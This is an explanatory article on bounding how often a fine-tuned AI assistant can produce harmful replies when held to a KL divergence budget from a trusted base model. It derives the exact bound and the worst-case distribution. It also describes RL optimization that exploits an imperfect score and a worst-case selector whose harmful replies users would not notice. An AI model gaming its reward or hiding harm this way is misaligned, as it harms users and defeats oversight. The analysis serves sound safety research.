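# Bounding the probability of a harmful event from a KL divergence budget

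## Base distribution, harm event and divergence budget

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced by Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler in 1951, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. An engineer who wants a more useful version of a system that already behaves acceptably can require that the new version's outputs differ from the old one's by no more than a fixed amount of KL divergence, called a KL budget. If the old system does something harmful very rarely, how often could the new one do it and still stay within the budget?

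Such budgets arise mainly in the training of language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high score more probable. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, and hard enough optimization can produce outputs that score well but are useless. To prevent this, developers have commonly subtracted from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model, usually called the base model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) described all the leading language models of the time as products of this method. But a penalty does not cap the divergence, and in the paper's trials, once the model found a strategy with a high enough score, the score outweighed the penalty. The researchers therefore gave a model a KL budget in the strict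 sense, a total divergence it could not exceed, and tested budgets of 10 and 20 nats (a unit explained below) over conversations of 256 tokens, or word fragments.

### An assistant that is harmful once in a million

The running example is an AI assistant that receives a prompt and draws a complete reply at random from a very large set of possible replies. The base distribution, P, gives each possible reply x a probability P(x). People trust this distribution, perhaps because they have used the assistant for a long time and know how it usually behaves.

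Suppose a training run then adjusts the assistant, a filter discards some of its replies, or a person picks among several drafts. We call each of these a "selector". Replies now come from the selected distribution, Q, in which a reply x has probability Q(x).

The harm event, E, is the set of all harmful replies, such as those that would injure a person who followed them. Someone has to decide which replies belong in E before the mathematics can be applied. Summing P(x) over the replies in E gives P(E), the base harm rate, written p. Summing Q(x) over the same replies gives Q(E), the probability of harm after selection, which is the number that matters and is usually unknown. In the example, p is one in a million, or 0.000001, and the KL budget, D, is 1 nat.

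### Measuring the departure from the base

Everything starts from the likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which selection changes the probability of a reply. Suppose for a moment that the assistant has only three possible replies:

| Reply | P(x) | Q(x) | Likelihood ratio | Base-2 logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Long answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | +1 |
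| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The KL divergence is the average of the logarithms in the last column, for replies drawn from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log( Q(x) / P(x) ), summed over all replies x.

For the values in the table, the divergence is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.25 bits. The unit is bits because the logarithms are base 2. Natural logarithms, written ln, give the divergence in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats (and one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the divergence is about 0.173 nats. The budget of 1 nat would allow a divergence nearly six times as large.

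KL divergence is the average of these logarithms under Q, and individual logarithms can be negative, as the short answer shows. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) states the standard result that the average is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cohen and colleagues interpret its size in terms of an observer who sees a reply but does not know whether it came from Q or P. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the evidence the reply provides in favour of Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the expected evidence when the reply comes from Q.

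For questions about harm it is often enough to know whether a reply falls in E. That reduces each distribution to a single number, the chance of "yes". The KL divergence between two such yes/no distributions, with chances q and p, is the binary KL:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The order of the two numbers matters. kl(0.5‖0.1) is 0.51 nats, while kl(0.1‖0.5) is 0.37 nats. In the running example, suppose selection raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in a hundred. The first term is 0.01 × ln(10,000), about 0.092. The second is about −0.010, because harmless replies have become slightly less likely, so the total is 0.082 nats.

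Seldin's treatment gives a concrete meaning to 0.082 nats. If the true chance of "yes" is p, then the probability that exactly a fraction q of n independent draws come out "yes" is at most e raised to the power −n · kl(q‖p). So the probability that the unmodified assistant would give exactly ten harmful replies in a thousand is at most e to the power −82, or about 2 in 10³⁶. A thousand replies would therefore leave no real doubt that something had changed, but the budget applies to a single reply, which on average carries very little evidence of a change.

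The last measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under P and Q. In the table, the long answer has the largest difference, going from 0.25 to 0.50, so the distance is 0.25. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) uses an equivalent definition, half the sum of the absolute differences across outcomes. Here that is half of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0, again 0.25. By definition, Q(E) can exceed P(E) by at most the total variation distance for any event E.

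### Selection in bits

If a selector keeps only the best 1 in 2^k of the base's replies, ranked by some standard, its KL divergence from the base is exactly k bits. The replies it keeps had a total probability of 1/2^k under P. Their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each one grows by a factor of 2^k. The KL divergence is the average base-2 logarithm of that factor, which is k for every reply that remains.

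Keeping the better half therefore uses 1 bit of divergence, and keeping the best 1 in 1,024 uses 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. A budget of 1 nat is enough to keep about the best 37 percent of base replies, since 1/e is about 0.37. In general, *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) proves in one line that restricting P to any set A of replies, and rescaling, gives a KL divergence of log(1/P(A)) from P.

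No cheaper way exists to make sure that every reply lands in A. Write P_A for the base distribution after restriction to A. For a reply in A, P(x) equals P(A) · P_A(x), so for any Q that puts all its probability on A the average logarithm splits into two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_A) + log(1/P(A)).

The first part cannot be negative, and it is zero only when Q is P_A. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) uses this argument to characterize the conditional distribution as the one that makes the event certain with the least KL divergence from the original distribution.

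*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) also proposed counting selection in bits. It scores an outcome by the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good. A one-in-a-million result then scores 19.9 bits, a figure that also appears in *How to measure optimisation power*. Unlike KL divergence, which describes a whole distribution, this score applies to a single outcome. The two agree in the case above, where a reply that only just ranks among the best 1 in 2^k scores k bits.

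Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely at the start. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, so that two bits means the default had a one-in-four chance of doing as well. A reader of that post objected that finding the right default is most of the problem, since a taco is easy to get in Berkeley but hard to get in a desert. A KL budget also depends on the choice of default, but it makes that choice explicit. The default is P, a particular system that its owners can run and sample from, and a guarantee relative to P is useful only to the extent that they have good reason to trust P.

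### Why limit this divergence and not another

KL(Q‖P) is attractive as a safety limit partly because a selector with any finite budget, however large, must assign probability zero to replies that the base never gives. If P(x) is zero and Q(x) is not, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and so is the divergence. A harm event that is impossible under the base is therefore also impossible under the selector.

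Total variation distance offers no such protection. Under a limit of 0.01, a selector could still do something the base would never do in one reply out of a hundred. Cohen and colleagues also prove that when an agent pursues a flawed objective under a total variation limit, only the actions that are optimal for that objective gain probability, even if the base is a perfect copy of the trusted behaviour. Total variation also depends only on the absolute size of a change in probability, so it is about 0.01 both when the chance of harm rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and when it rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is 0.0002 nats for the first rise and 0.082 nats for the second, which is about 400 times as large.

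The other property is that making a rare event common requires a large divergence. In the running example, by the rule for restriction, a selector that makes every reply harmful must diverge from the base distribution by at least ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, far more than a budget of 1 nat allows. If the assistant had just two possible replies, one harmful and one harmless, even a 50% chance of harm would require 6.2 nats.

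Cohen and colleagues write that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base remain very unlikely under this kind of limit. This is true if the budget is small enough and the harm rare enough, but it is not obvious that the running example meets those conditions. With the same two replies, a selector could raise the chance of harm ten-thousandfold, to 1 percent, and use about a twelfth of its 1 nat. The divergence is an average over replies drawn from Q, so if 99 replies in 100 are harmless and nearly as probable as before, even an enormous likelihood ratio on the remaining one adds little to the average. It is hard to judge by eye whether a budget is tight or loose, which is why the bound should be calculated exactly.

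### The worst-case problem

The exact problem is the following. Given a base distribution P, a harm event E and a budget D, find

the largest value of Q(E), over all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ D.

That largest value is the permitted harm. A distribution Q that attains it is a worst-case distribution.

The problem assumes nothing about the selector's objective. It covers every Q within the budget, including those of a selector that uses the whole budget to cause harm. This choice is deliberately pessimistic, and it lets developers apply the bound without knowing what training has taught a model to favour, which is much harder to establish than how far the model has moved from its base. A particular optimizer may do far less harm than the worst case. One that uses its 1 nat to keep the best 37 percent of base replies multiplies no reply's probability by more than e, so it cannot raise the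 chance of harm above 2.7 in a million. For an arbitrary selector with the same budget, the chance of harm can reach about 9.5 percent, by the calculation in the next section.

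## The exact bound and the distribution that reaches it

A selector with a KL budget of D nats can raise the chance of harm to at most q, the larger solution of kl(q‖p) = D. We can prove this with a little algebra, and the proof also gives us the selector that reaches this bound.

### From whole replies to a yes or no

Write q for Q(E), the chance of harm after selection. Drawing a reply from Q is equivalent to drawing it in two stages: first decide whether the reply will be harmful, which happens with probability q, and then pick a particular reply of that kind. So for a harmful reply x, Q(x) = q · Q(x|E), where Q(x|E) is the probability of x among the harmful replies alone. The base distribution splits in the same way, into P(x) = p · P(x|E). The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a sum of two parts:

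ln( Q(x)/P(x) ) = ln(q/p) + ln( Q(x|E)/P(x|E) ).

The first part is the same for every harmful reply. The second measures how much selection has changed the mix of harmful replies, for instance by favouring one dangerous recipe over another. The same split applies to harmless replies, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p.

KL(Q‖P) is the average of these logarithms over replies drawn from Q. Harmful replies make up a fraction q of the draws. They contribute q · ln(q/p), plus q times the average of the second part, which is itself a KL divergence, this time between the two mixes of harmful replies. Adding the harmless replies gives

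KL(Q‖P) = kl(q‖p) + q · KL( Q(·|E) ‖ P(·|E) ) + (1 − q) · KL( Q(·|not E) ‖ P(·|not E) ).

So far this is an equality. The last two terms are KL divergences with non-negative weights, so neither can be negative, and dropping them can only make the right-hand side smaller. What remains is the bound:

kl( Q(E) ‖ P(E) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

(If q is 0 or 1, one of the two mixes does not exist, but its weight is zero and the argument still works.)

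We can check this with the assistant that has three possible replies. Let the event be "anything but the short answer", which has probability 0.50 under the base and 0.75 after selection. The binary KL is 0.189 bits. Within the event, the base splits its probability equally between the long answer and the refusal, while the selector gives the long answer two thirds. The divergence between these two splits is 0.082 bits, which contributes 0.061 bits when weighted by the event's probability after selection, 0.75. Outside the event there is only one reply, so it contributes nothing. The total is 0.25 bits, as before, and recording only whether the reply was short would leave out the 0.061 bits.

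This is the data-processing inequality for a yes/no description. Liu and Xiong (2026) state it in this form, for any event, in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, which analyses a central model that directs a team of AI agents. The inequality also holds when whether a reply leads to harm depends partly on chance. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI systems that advise people on decisions, proves that a KL limit on a system's outputs is also a KL limit on the actions that follow from them. The argument pairs each reply with the action it leads to. If people respond to a given reply in the same way whichever distribution it came from, the probability of the action given the reply multiplies both P and Q, so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. The pairs therefore have the same divergence as the replies, and looking only at the actions cannot increase it.

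This extension is useful for safety because E can now be an event such as "somebody gets hurt", not just a set of texts, with p as the probability of that event under the base system. But the condition about people's responses can fail. If users trust the new version more and check its advice less before following it, the factors no longer cancel, and injuries can become more common than the bound allows even though the replies stay within budget.

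### Solving for the permitted harm

To turn the inequality into a limit on q, hold p fixed and ask how kl(q‖p) changes as q increases. Its slope is

ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

the logarithm of the odds of harm under Q divided by the odds under P. At q = p the two odds are equal and the slope is zero. For every larger q the slope is positive, so the binary KL climbs steadily from 0 at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1. It therefore equals any D between those two values exactly once above p, and that value of q is the permitted harm. Once D reaches ln(1/p), even certain harm is within the budget and the permitted harm is 1.

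The same root appears in reinforcement learning when an agent's model of the world may be wrong. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the worst-case probability that a system stays in its current state when the true probabilities may differ from the assumed ones by a KL divergence of δ. This worst-case probability is the equation's only solution above the assumed value.

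There can also be a solution below p, which is the lowest probability of harm a selector could reach using the whole budget. This solution rarely exists for rare harms, because the binary KL rises only to ln(1/(1 − p)) as q falls from p to zero. In the running example, that is about a millionth of a nat, and a selector with any larger budget can eliminate harm completely. The budget therefore matters only as a limit on how much a selector can raise the probability of a rare harm.

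The equation kl(q‖p) = D has no simple formula for q, but bisection finds it quickly. The search starts with the interval from p to 1. Each step calculates the binary KL at the midpoint, then keeps the lower half of the interval if the result is more than D and the upper half if it is less. With p at one in a million and D at 1 nat, the first few steps are as follows.

| Trial value of q | kl(q‖p) in nats | Interval that still contains the root |
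|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.21 | p to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.89 | p to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 1.35 | p to 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.63 | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 0.0938 | 0.98 | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 0.1094 | 1.17 | 0.0938 to 0.1094 |

Twenty steps locate the root to within one part in a million, at 0.0951. With fewer steps, the upper end of the interval is the safe value to report, because the true bound is never above it.

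A budget of 1 nat permits harm in up to about 9.5 percent of replies, 95,000 times the base rate. A budget of 10 nats, the smaller of the two that Cohen and colleagues tested, permits harm in up to 76 percent of replies when applied to this example. At 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) or more, the bound permits harm in every reply.

The slope of the binary KL increases with q, so each additional nat raises the maximum probability of harm by slightly less than the one before. A budget of 0.1 nats allows a probability of up to 1.2 percent. Halving the budget from 2 nats to 1 reduces the maximum by slightly less than half, from 17.9 percent to 9.5 percent.

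### The selector that does the most harm

An upper bound may be too pessimistic, if no selector can actually reach it. This one is not. The proof discarded two terms, so a selector reaches the bound if it makes both of them zero, and it can do that by leaving the mix of harmful replies and the mix of harmless replies exactly as they were. It multiplies the probability of every harmful reply by one factor and that of every harmless reply by another:

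Q(x) = (q/p) · P(x) if x is harmful, and Q(x) = ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) · P(x) if it is not.

The harmful probabilities now add up to q and the harmless ones to 1 − q, as they should. Another way to write the same distribution is

Q = q · P(·|E) + (1 − q) · P(·|not E).

The selector's KL divergence from the base is exactly kl(q‖p). If q is the root for a budget D, the selector uses exactly D nats and gives the harm event the maximum permitted probability, so it is the worst-case distribution. The construction works for any base distribution and any harm event with p between 0 and 1, so the permitted harm depends only on p and D, regardless of how many replies the assistant can give.

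For the running example the factors are:

| KL budget (nats) | Permitted harm | Factor for each harmful reply | Factor for each harmless reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11,900 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,100 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 17.9% | 178,700 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 41.1% | 410,900 | 0.589 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 763,400 | 0.237 |
| 13.8 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The 1-nat selector chooses randomly between two procedures for each reply. About nine times out of ten, it answers as the base assistant does when the base assistant is harmless. Otherwise, it draws replies from the base assistant until a harmful one appears, which takes about a million draws on average, and sends that one. Most users would notice nothing unusual, because the harmless replies come in the same proportions as before.

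Any other selector with the same chance of harm has a larger divergence. Suppose the harmful set consists of a thousand replies, each with a base probability of one in a billion, and a selector only ever picks one of them. This change in the mix of harmful replies adds q · ln(1,000), or about 6.9q nats, to the divergence. Within a budget of 1 nat, this selector can produce a harmful reply at most 5.9 percent of the time. The worst-case selector produces harmful replies in the same proportions as the base.

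A small example in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how large the discarded terms can be. The paper is about models that learn to give correct answers, but the algebra is the same for any event. The base model has five possible outputs, and the three valid ones have a total probability of 0.5. One candidate model gives a valid output 98 percent of the time, but it puts 88 percent of its probability on a single output. Its divergence from the base model is 1.22 nats. The binary KL between 0.98 and 0.5 is only 0.60 nats, so more than half of the divergence comes from changing the mix of valid outputs, which doesn't make a valid output more likely.

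Philosophers know the two-factor distribution as the result of Jeffrey conditioning. Richard Jeffrey proposed this as the way to revise one's beliefs when experience changes the probability of E to q without making E certain. Probabilities conditional on E, or on its absence, stay the same. In information theory, the distribution is an I-projection, Imre Csiszár's term for the member of a set of distributions that has the least KL divergence from a given starting point. Here the set contains every distribution that gives E probability q. The split of KL(Q‖P) proves that the two-factor distribution has the least divergence in this set. No other distribution in the set does as well, because a KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions.

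When q is 1, the harmless replies disappear and the result is ordinary conditioning, the restriction rule of the previous section. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use this case for a benign purpose, to retrain a reasoning model so that its answers pass a safety filter while changing the model as little as possible. By the restriction rule, the training target with the least divergence is the distribution of the model's own accepted answers. Accepted answers from a teacher model add to the divergence if they are distributed differently. The rule applies to the training target, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not by itself determine how well the retrained model performs.

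### How ordinary training could arrive there

The worst-case distribution might look like something only a malicious designer would build. In fact it is what the standard method of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, if the reward happens to favour the harm event and nothing else. Suppose the reward is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and training maximizes

Q(E) − β · KL(Q‖P),

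where β is the weight of the penalty. As Dymetman explains, the best distribution for a yes/no reward multiplies the base probability of each rewarded output by e^(1/β) and then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. That is again one factor for the harmful replies and another for the rest.

β determines how much harm results. The harmful factor divided by the harmless factor is e^(1/β), which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the odds of harm. In the running example with 1 nat, this is about 105,000. Its natural logarithm is 11.56, so β is 1/11.56, or 0.086. A perfectly optimized training run with that reward and penalty would produce a model that is harmful in 9.5 percent of its replies.

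Real training runs do not optimize perfectly. Dymetman argues that as β becomes small, a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly will tend to concentrate on a few rewarded outputs instead of preserving the base model's mix. By the calculation above, such a model is less harmful than its KL divergence allows. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer would need to know how the mix had changed to rely on it.

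### The same bound in robust optimization

Operations researchers arrived at this function from a different problem. Engineers and investors often accept a plan on the condition that it fails with at most some small probability, say 10 percent, which is called a chance constraint. They calculate that probability from an estimated distribution, which may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimization addresses this by choosing the plan that does best under the worst distribution in some set around the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

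If the set contains every distribution within a fixed KL divergence of the estimate, the problem is the same as the one in this section, with the estimate as P, the unknown truth as Q, and failure of the plan as the event E. Hu and Hong proved in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013) that a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure, holds for every distribution in such a set exactly when the probability of failure under the estimate alone meets a stricter limit.

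Hu and Hong got there by solving for the worst-case likelihood ratio with Lagrangian duality. A shorter route to their central formula starts from the two-factor distributions. Choose any positive number t, multiply the base probability of every harmful reply by e^t, and rescale. The total before rescaling is 1 + p(e^t − 1), so the divergence of Q from this new distribution is

KL(Q‖P) − t · Q(E) + ln( 1 + p(e^t − 1) ).

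A divergence cannot be negative, and KL(Q‖P) is at most D. Therefore

Q(E) ≤ ( D + ln( 1 + p(e^t − 1) ) ) / t.

This bound holds for every positive t, so it is a convenient check on a bisection program. In the running example with 1 nat, t = 10 gives a limit of 10.2 percent. The best choice is t = 11.56, the logarithm of the odds ratio found earlier, which gives 9.5 percent, the same limit as the binary KL.

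The stricter limit comes from the same inequality, solved for p. To keep the worst-case probability of failure at or below a tolerated level b, it is enough that for some t

p ≤ ( e^(t·b − D) − 1 ) / ( e^t − 1 ),

and the largest value of the right-hand side over all t is Hu and Hong's adjusted level. They calculated that for a tolerated level of 10 percent and a divergence of 1 nat it is about 1.76 in a million. Substituting that for p, with q at 0.1, gives a binary KL of 1.000 nats. So their number is the inverse of the calculation in this section, found by a method that never mentions data processing.

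Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, reached the result by another route, which Hu and Hong acknowledge. Their proof covers a whole family of divergences. For total variation distance, the stricter limit is the old limit minus the distance, which matches the rule that no event's probability can change by more than that distance. For KL divergence, they found no closed form and recommended computing the limit by bisection. They call the stricter limit the perturbed risk level, a term that *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) still uses. One of their propositions writes the divergence directly in terms of the old and new limits, and the expression is exactly the binary KL divergence. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) credit both teams with the equivalence in their review of the field, *Distributionally Robust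 Optimization*. Wei (2020), in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods*, teaches it to engineers who plan energy systems.

The two settings differ in where D comes from. For Jiang and Guan, D reflects ignorance about the true distribution, so it shrinks as data accumulate, and with enough data the stricter limit returns to the original one. A developer who adjusts an assistant may know both distributions. D then reflects a deliberate change, and collecting more data about the base would not reduce it.

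Hu and Hong also proved that the plan with the lowest probability of failure under the estimate has the lowest worst-case probability of failure, unless the divergence allowed is so large that every plan's worst case is certain failure. This helps in choosing between base systems, because if two assistants have the same KL budget, the one with the lower base harm rate never has higher permitted harm.

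### When the event is one that developers want

The bound holds for any event E, harmful or not. If E is a correct answer, the inequality gives the minimum KL divergence needed for training to make correct answers common. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses the same reduction to study systems that learn by imitating their own successful attempts. It groups all actions but one into a single outcome, which turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on how probable that one rare action can become.

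*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this bound to mathematical reasoning. In a common training method, a model attempts each problem many times and learns from an attempt that an automatic checker accepts. With more attempts, the method can include problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem once in N attempts, raising its success rate to η requires a divergence of at least kl(η‖1/N), which for large N is roughly η · ln N minus a term that depends only on η. Reaching 90 percent takes at least 0.37 nats on a problem that the model already solves half the time, and at least 2.18 nats on one that it solves once in sixteen attempts.

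Rao and colleagues conclude that developers should make only two or three attempts at each problem and have the model correct its failures. In their trials with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, this approach averaged 22.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, while the standard method averaged 21.7 with two attempts per problem and 20.7 with sixteen. The inequality proves that the harder problems need a larger change to the model, but not that this change caused the lower score. Another likely cause is wrong answers that the checker accepted. Human graders found that these made up 28 percent of the accepted answers on problems that needed two attempts, and 49 percent on problems that needed five to eight.

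## Why the permitted harm falls only with the logarithm of the base rate

Starting from a safer base assistant reduces the permitted harm much less than it reduces the base harm rate. With a budget of 1 nat, a base assistant that is harmful in one reply in a million can become harmful in up to 9.5 percent of replies. If the base rate is instead one in a trillion, a million times lower, the limit falls only to 4.3 percent. This is because the base rate affects the exact bound almost entirely through its logarithm, whose magnitude only doubles between these two rates.

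### A formula in place of a search

Separating the logarithms in the binary KL gives

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(1/p) + (1 − q) · ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q),

where h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes/no outcome is. The entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 or 0.693 nats, when both outcomes are equally likely. The middle term is never negative. If we drop it and put ln 2 in place of h(q), the right-hand side can only get smaller, so every selector with a budget of D satisfies

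q · ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ D, which means q ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

We call this the logarithmic bound. Unlike the exact bound, it needs no bisection. In the running example it gives 1.693/13.816, or 12.3 percent.

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, describe this bound as the most classical of its kind. It is the main step in Fano's inequality, which limits how often a statistician can correctly guess which of N distributions produced some data. A guess that ignores the data is right once in N times, so 1/N replaces p. The paper also gives a slightly tighter bound, with ln(2 − p) in place of ln 2. The two are practically the same for rare events, but they differ for an event with a base rate of one half. There, the version with ln 2 never gives less than 100 percent. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the tighter version gives 73 percent, close to the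 exact 72 percent.

The table compares the logarithmic bound with the exact one for a budget of 1 nat.

| Base harm rate | ln(1/p) | Permitted harm (exact) | Logarithmic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 6.9 | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The third column declines slowly because of the term q · ln(1/p), the only part of the binary KL that depends noticeably on p when p is small. Making the harm ten times rarer under the base adds q · ln 10, or about 2.3q nats, to the divergence a selector needs for a harm probability of q. For a harm probability of 1 percent, that is 0.023 nats. A selector needs 0.082 nats to reach 1 percent from a base rate of one in a million and 0.151 nats from one in a billion, so making the harm a thousand times rarer under the base less than doubles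 the required divergence.

Once the permitted harm is small, it is roughly proportional to 1/ln(1/p). To halve it, the developers have to double the logarithm by squaring the base rate, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion. This change slightly more than halves the permitted harm because the entropy term also shrinks. Starting from one in a million, reducing the base rate to about one in 75 billion would halve it exactly.

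Reducing the permitted harm by repeatedly squaring the base rate soon becomes impractical. With a budget of 1 nat, the base rate would have to be about one in 10⁴⁶ to limit harm to 1 percent, and would need more than 434,000 zeros after the decimal point to limit it to one in a million. No amount of testing could confirm either rate. Reducing the budget works much better. At the original base rate of one in a million, a budget of 0.082 nats limits harm to 1 percent.

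### How much slack the formula has

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, prove the same bound in bits, so that ln 2 becomes 1:

Q(E) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + 1 ) / log₂( 1/P(E) ).

They also give an example in which the bound is tight. There are 2n possible outcomes, and half of them are harmful. The base distribution gives each harmful outcome a probability of 1/n², so the base harm rate is 1/n, and it divides the remaining probability equally among the harmless outcomes. The selected distribution makes all 2n outcomes equally likely, so its chance of harm is one half. If n is a million, its divergence from the base is 8.97 bits, and the bound is (8.97 + 1)/19.93 = 0.50, where 19.93 is the base-2 logarithm of a million. The bound is almost exact here because the proof substitutes one bit for the entropy of whether harm occurs, and that entropy is exactly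 one bit when the chance of harm is one half.

Bassily and colleagues remark that similar examples exist when the divergence stays constant. This is correct for the logarithm but not for the added bit. As the harm becomes rarer under a fixed budget, the permitted harm and its entropy both go to zero, so the exact bound approaches D/ln(1/p). For a budget of 1 nat, the factor by which the formula overstates the permitted harm approaches 1.69. In the table, it reaches 1.44 at a base rate of one in a trillion.

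Most of this slack is easy to recover by hand. Entropy increases with q up to one half, so if q is at most some bound b below one half, then h(q) is at most h(b), and h(b) can replace ln 2 in the formula. In the running example, the first bound of 12.3 percent has an entropy of 0.372 nats. Using that in place of 0.693 lowers the bound to 9.9 percent. Two more rounds give 9.6 and then 9.5 percent, and all of these figures are valid bounds.

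The formula is at its worst for small budgets. With a budget of zero the selected distribution has to equal the base, so harm stays at one in a million, but the formula gives 5 percent. Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan (2015), in *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors*, prove a bound that behaves better. The harmless replies can lower the binary KL by at most q, so

q · ln( q/(e·p) ) ≤ D.

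There are then two cases. Either q is at most e · √(2p), which is tiny when p is tiny, or q/(e·p) is at least √(2/p). In the second case the logarithm on the left is at least half of ln(2/p), and dividing by it gives a bound on q. Together, in nats,

Q(E) ≤ the larger of 2D / ( ln(1/p) + ln 2 ) and e · √(2p).

In the running example, the second quantity is 0.38 percent. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the first quantity is 1.4 percent, close to the exact 1.2 percent, while the logarithmic bound is 5.7 percent. With 1 nat, the logarithmic bound is tighter, at 12.3 percent compared with 13.8 percent for the two-case bound. The two bounds are equal at a budget of about 0.77 nats.

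Makarychev and colleagues needed this result for an algorithm that finds communities in a network, such as groups of friends. If the network comes from the random model the algorithm assumes, the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−ηm), where m is the expected number of connections and η sets the required accuracy. Real networks do not follow the model exactly. If the true distribution has a KL divergence of at most λm from the model, the bound on the chance of failure becomes 2λ/η. The first bound shrinks exponentially as m grows, but the second stays constant because the allowed divergence grows as fast as the logarithm of 1 over the first bound.

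### Rare harm is cheap because the divergence is an average

The permitted harm falls only with the logarithm of the base rate because the KL divergence, as noted earlier, averages the log likelihood ratio over the selected replies. Even an enormous likelihood ratio therefore adds little to the divergence if few of those replies have it.

In the worst-case distribution for a budget of 1 nat, each harmful reply is 95,100 times as likely as before, and the natural logarithm of that factor is 11.46. Only 9.5 percent of the selected replies are harmful, so they contribute 0.095 × 11.46, or 1.09 nats, to the average. The harmless replies, each slightly less likely than before, contribute −0.09 nats, which brings the total to 1 nat.

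If the base is a thousand times safer, the worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each harmful reply by about 59 million. That factor is 620 times as large as before, but its logarithm rises only from 11.46 to 17.89. The selector can stay within the same KL budget by making harmful replies 5.9 percent of the total instead of 9.5 percent.

Markov's inequality turns this explanation into a proof. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of a, it can be b or more in at most a fraction a/b of cases. For instance, if the average wait for a lift is one minute, at most a tenth of waits can last ten minutes or longer.

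The logarithm of the likelihood ratio can be negative, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. But the negative values can lower its average only slightly. Let A be the set of replies that Q makes less likely than P does, and let a be the probability of A under Q. By the same data-processing argument as before, these replies contribute at least a · ln(a/P(A)) to the divergence, which is at least a · ln a. The minimum of a · ln a is −1/e, or about −0.37 nats, when a is 1/e. Bassily and colleagues prove this as a separate lemma. If negative values are counted as zero, the logarithm therefore averages at most D + 0.37 under Q.

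Choose any threshold t above zero and divide the harmful replies in two.

- Some have a likelihood ratio of e^t or more. By Markov's inequality, all replies with such ratios, harmful or not, make up at most (D + 0.37)/t of the selected distribution.
- The others have a ratio below e^t. Their total probability under the base is at most p, so under Q it is at most e^t · p.

Adding the two gives

Q(E) ≤ (D + 0.37)/t + e^t · p.

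In the running example, the best threshold t is about 9.6, and the bound is 14.2 percent plus 1.5 percent, or 15.7 percent. This is looser than the logarithmic bound, but its two terms show where the logarithm comes from. The second term stays negligible until the ratio e^t gets close to 1/p, so we can raise t almost to ln(1/p), and the first term is then about (D + 0.37)/ln(1/p). A KL budget limits how often large ratios occur, and this limit tightens only in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio.

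The same effect appears in research on learning algorithms, for which Bassily and colleagues proved their bound. A learning algorithm overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Let Q be the distribution of pairs of a training sample and the rule the algorithm learned from it. Let P be the distribution in which the rule comes from an unrelated sample. KL(Q‖P) is then the mutual information between sample and rule, which is the number of bits of information the rule contains about its training examples.

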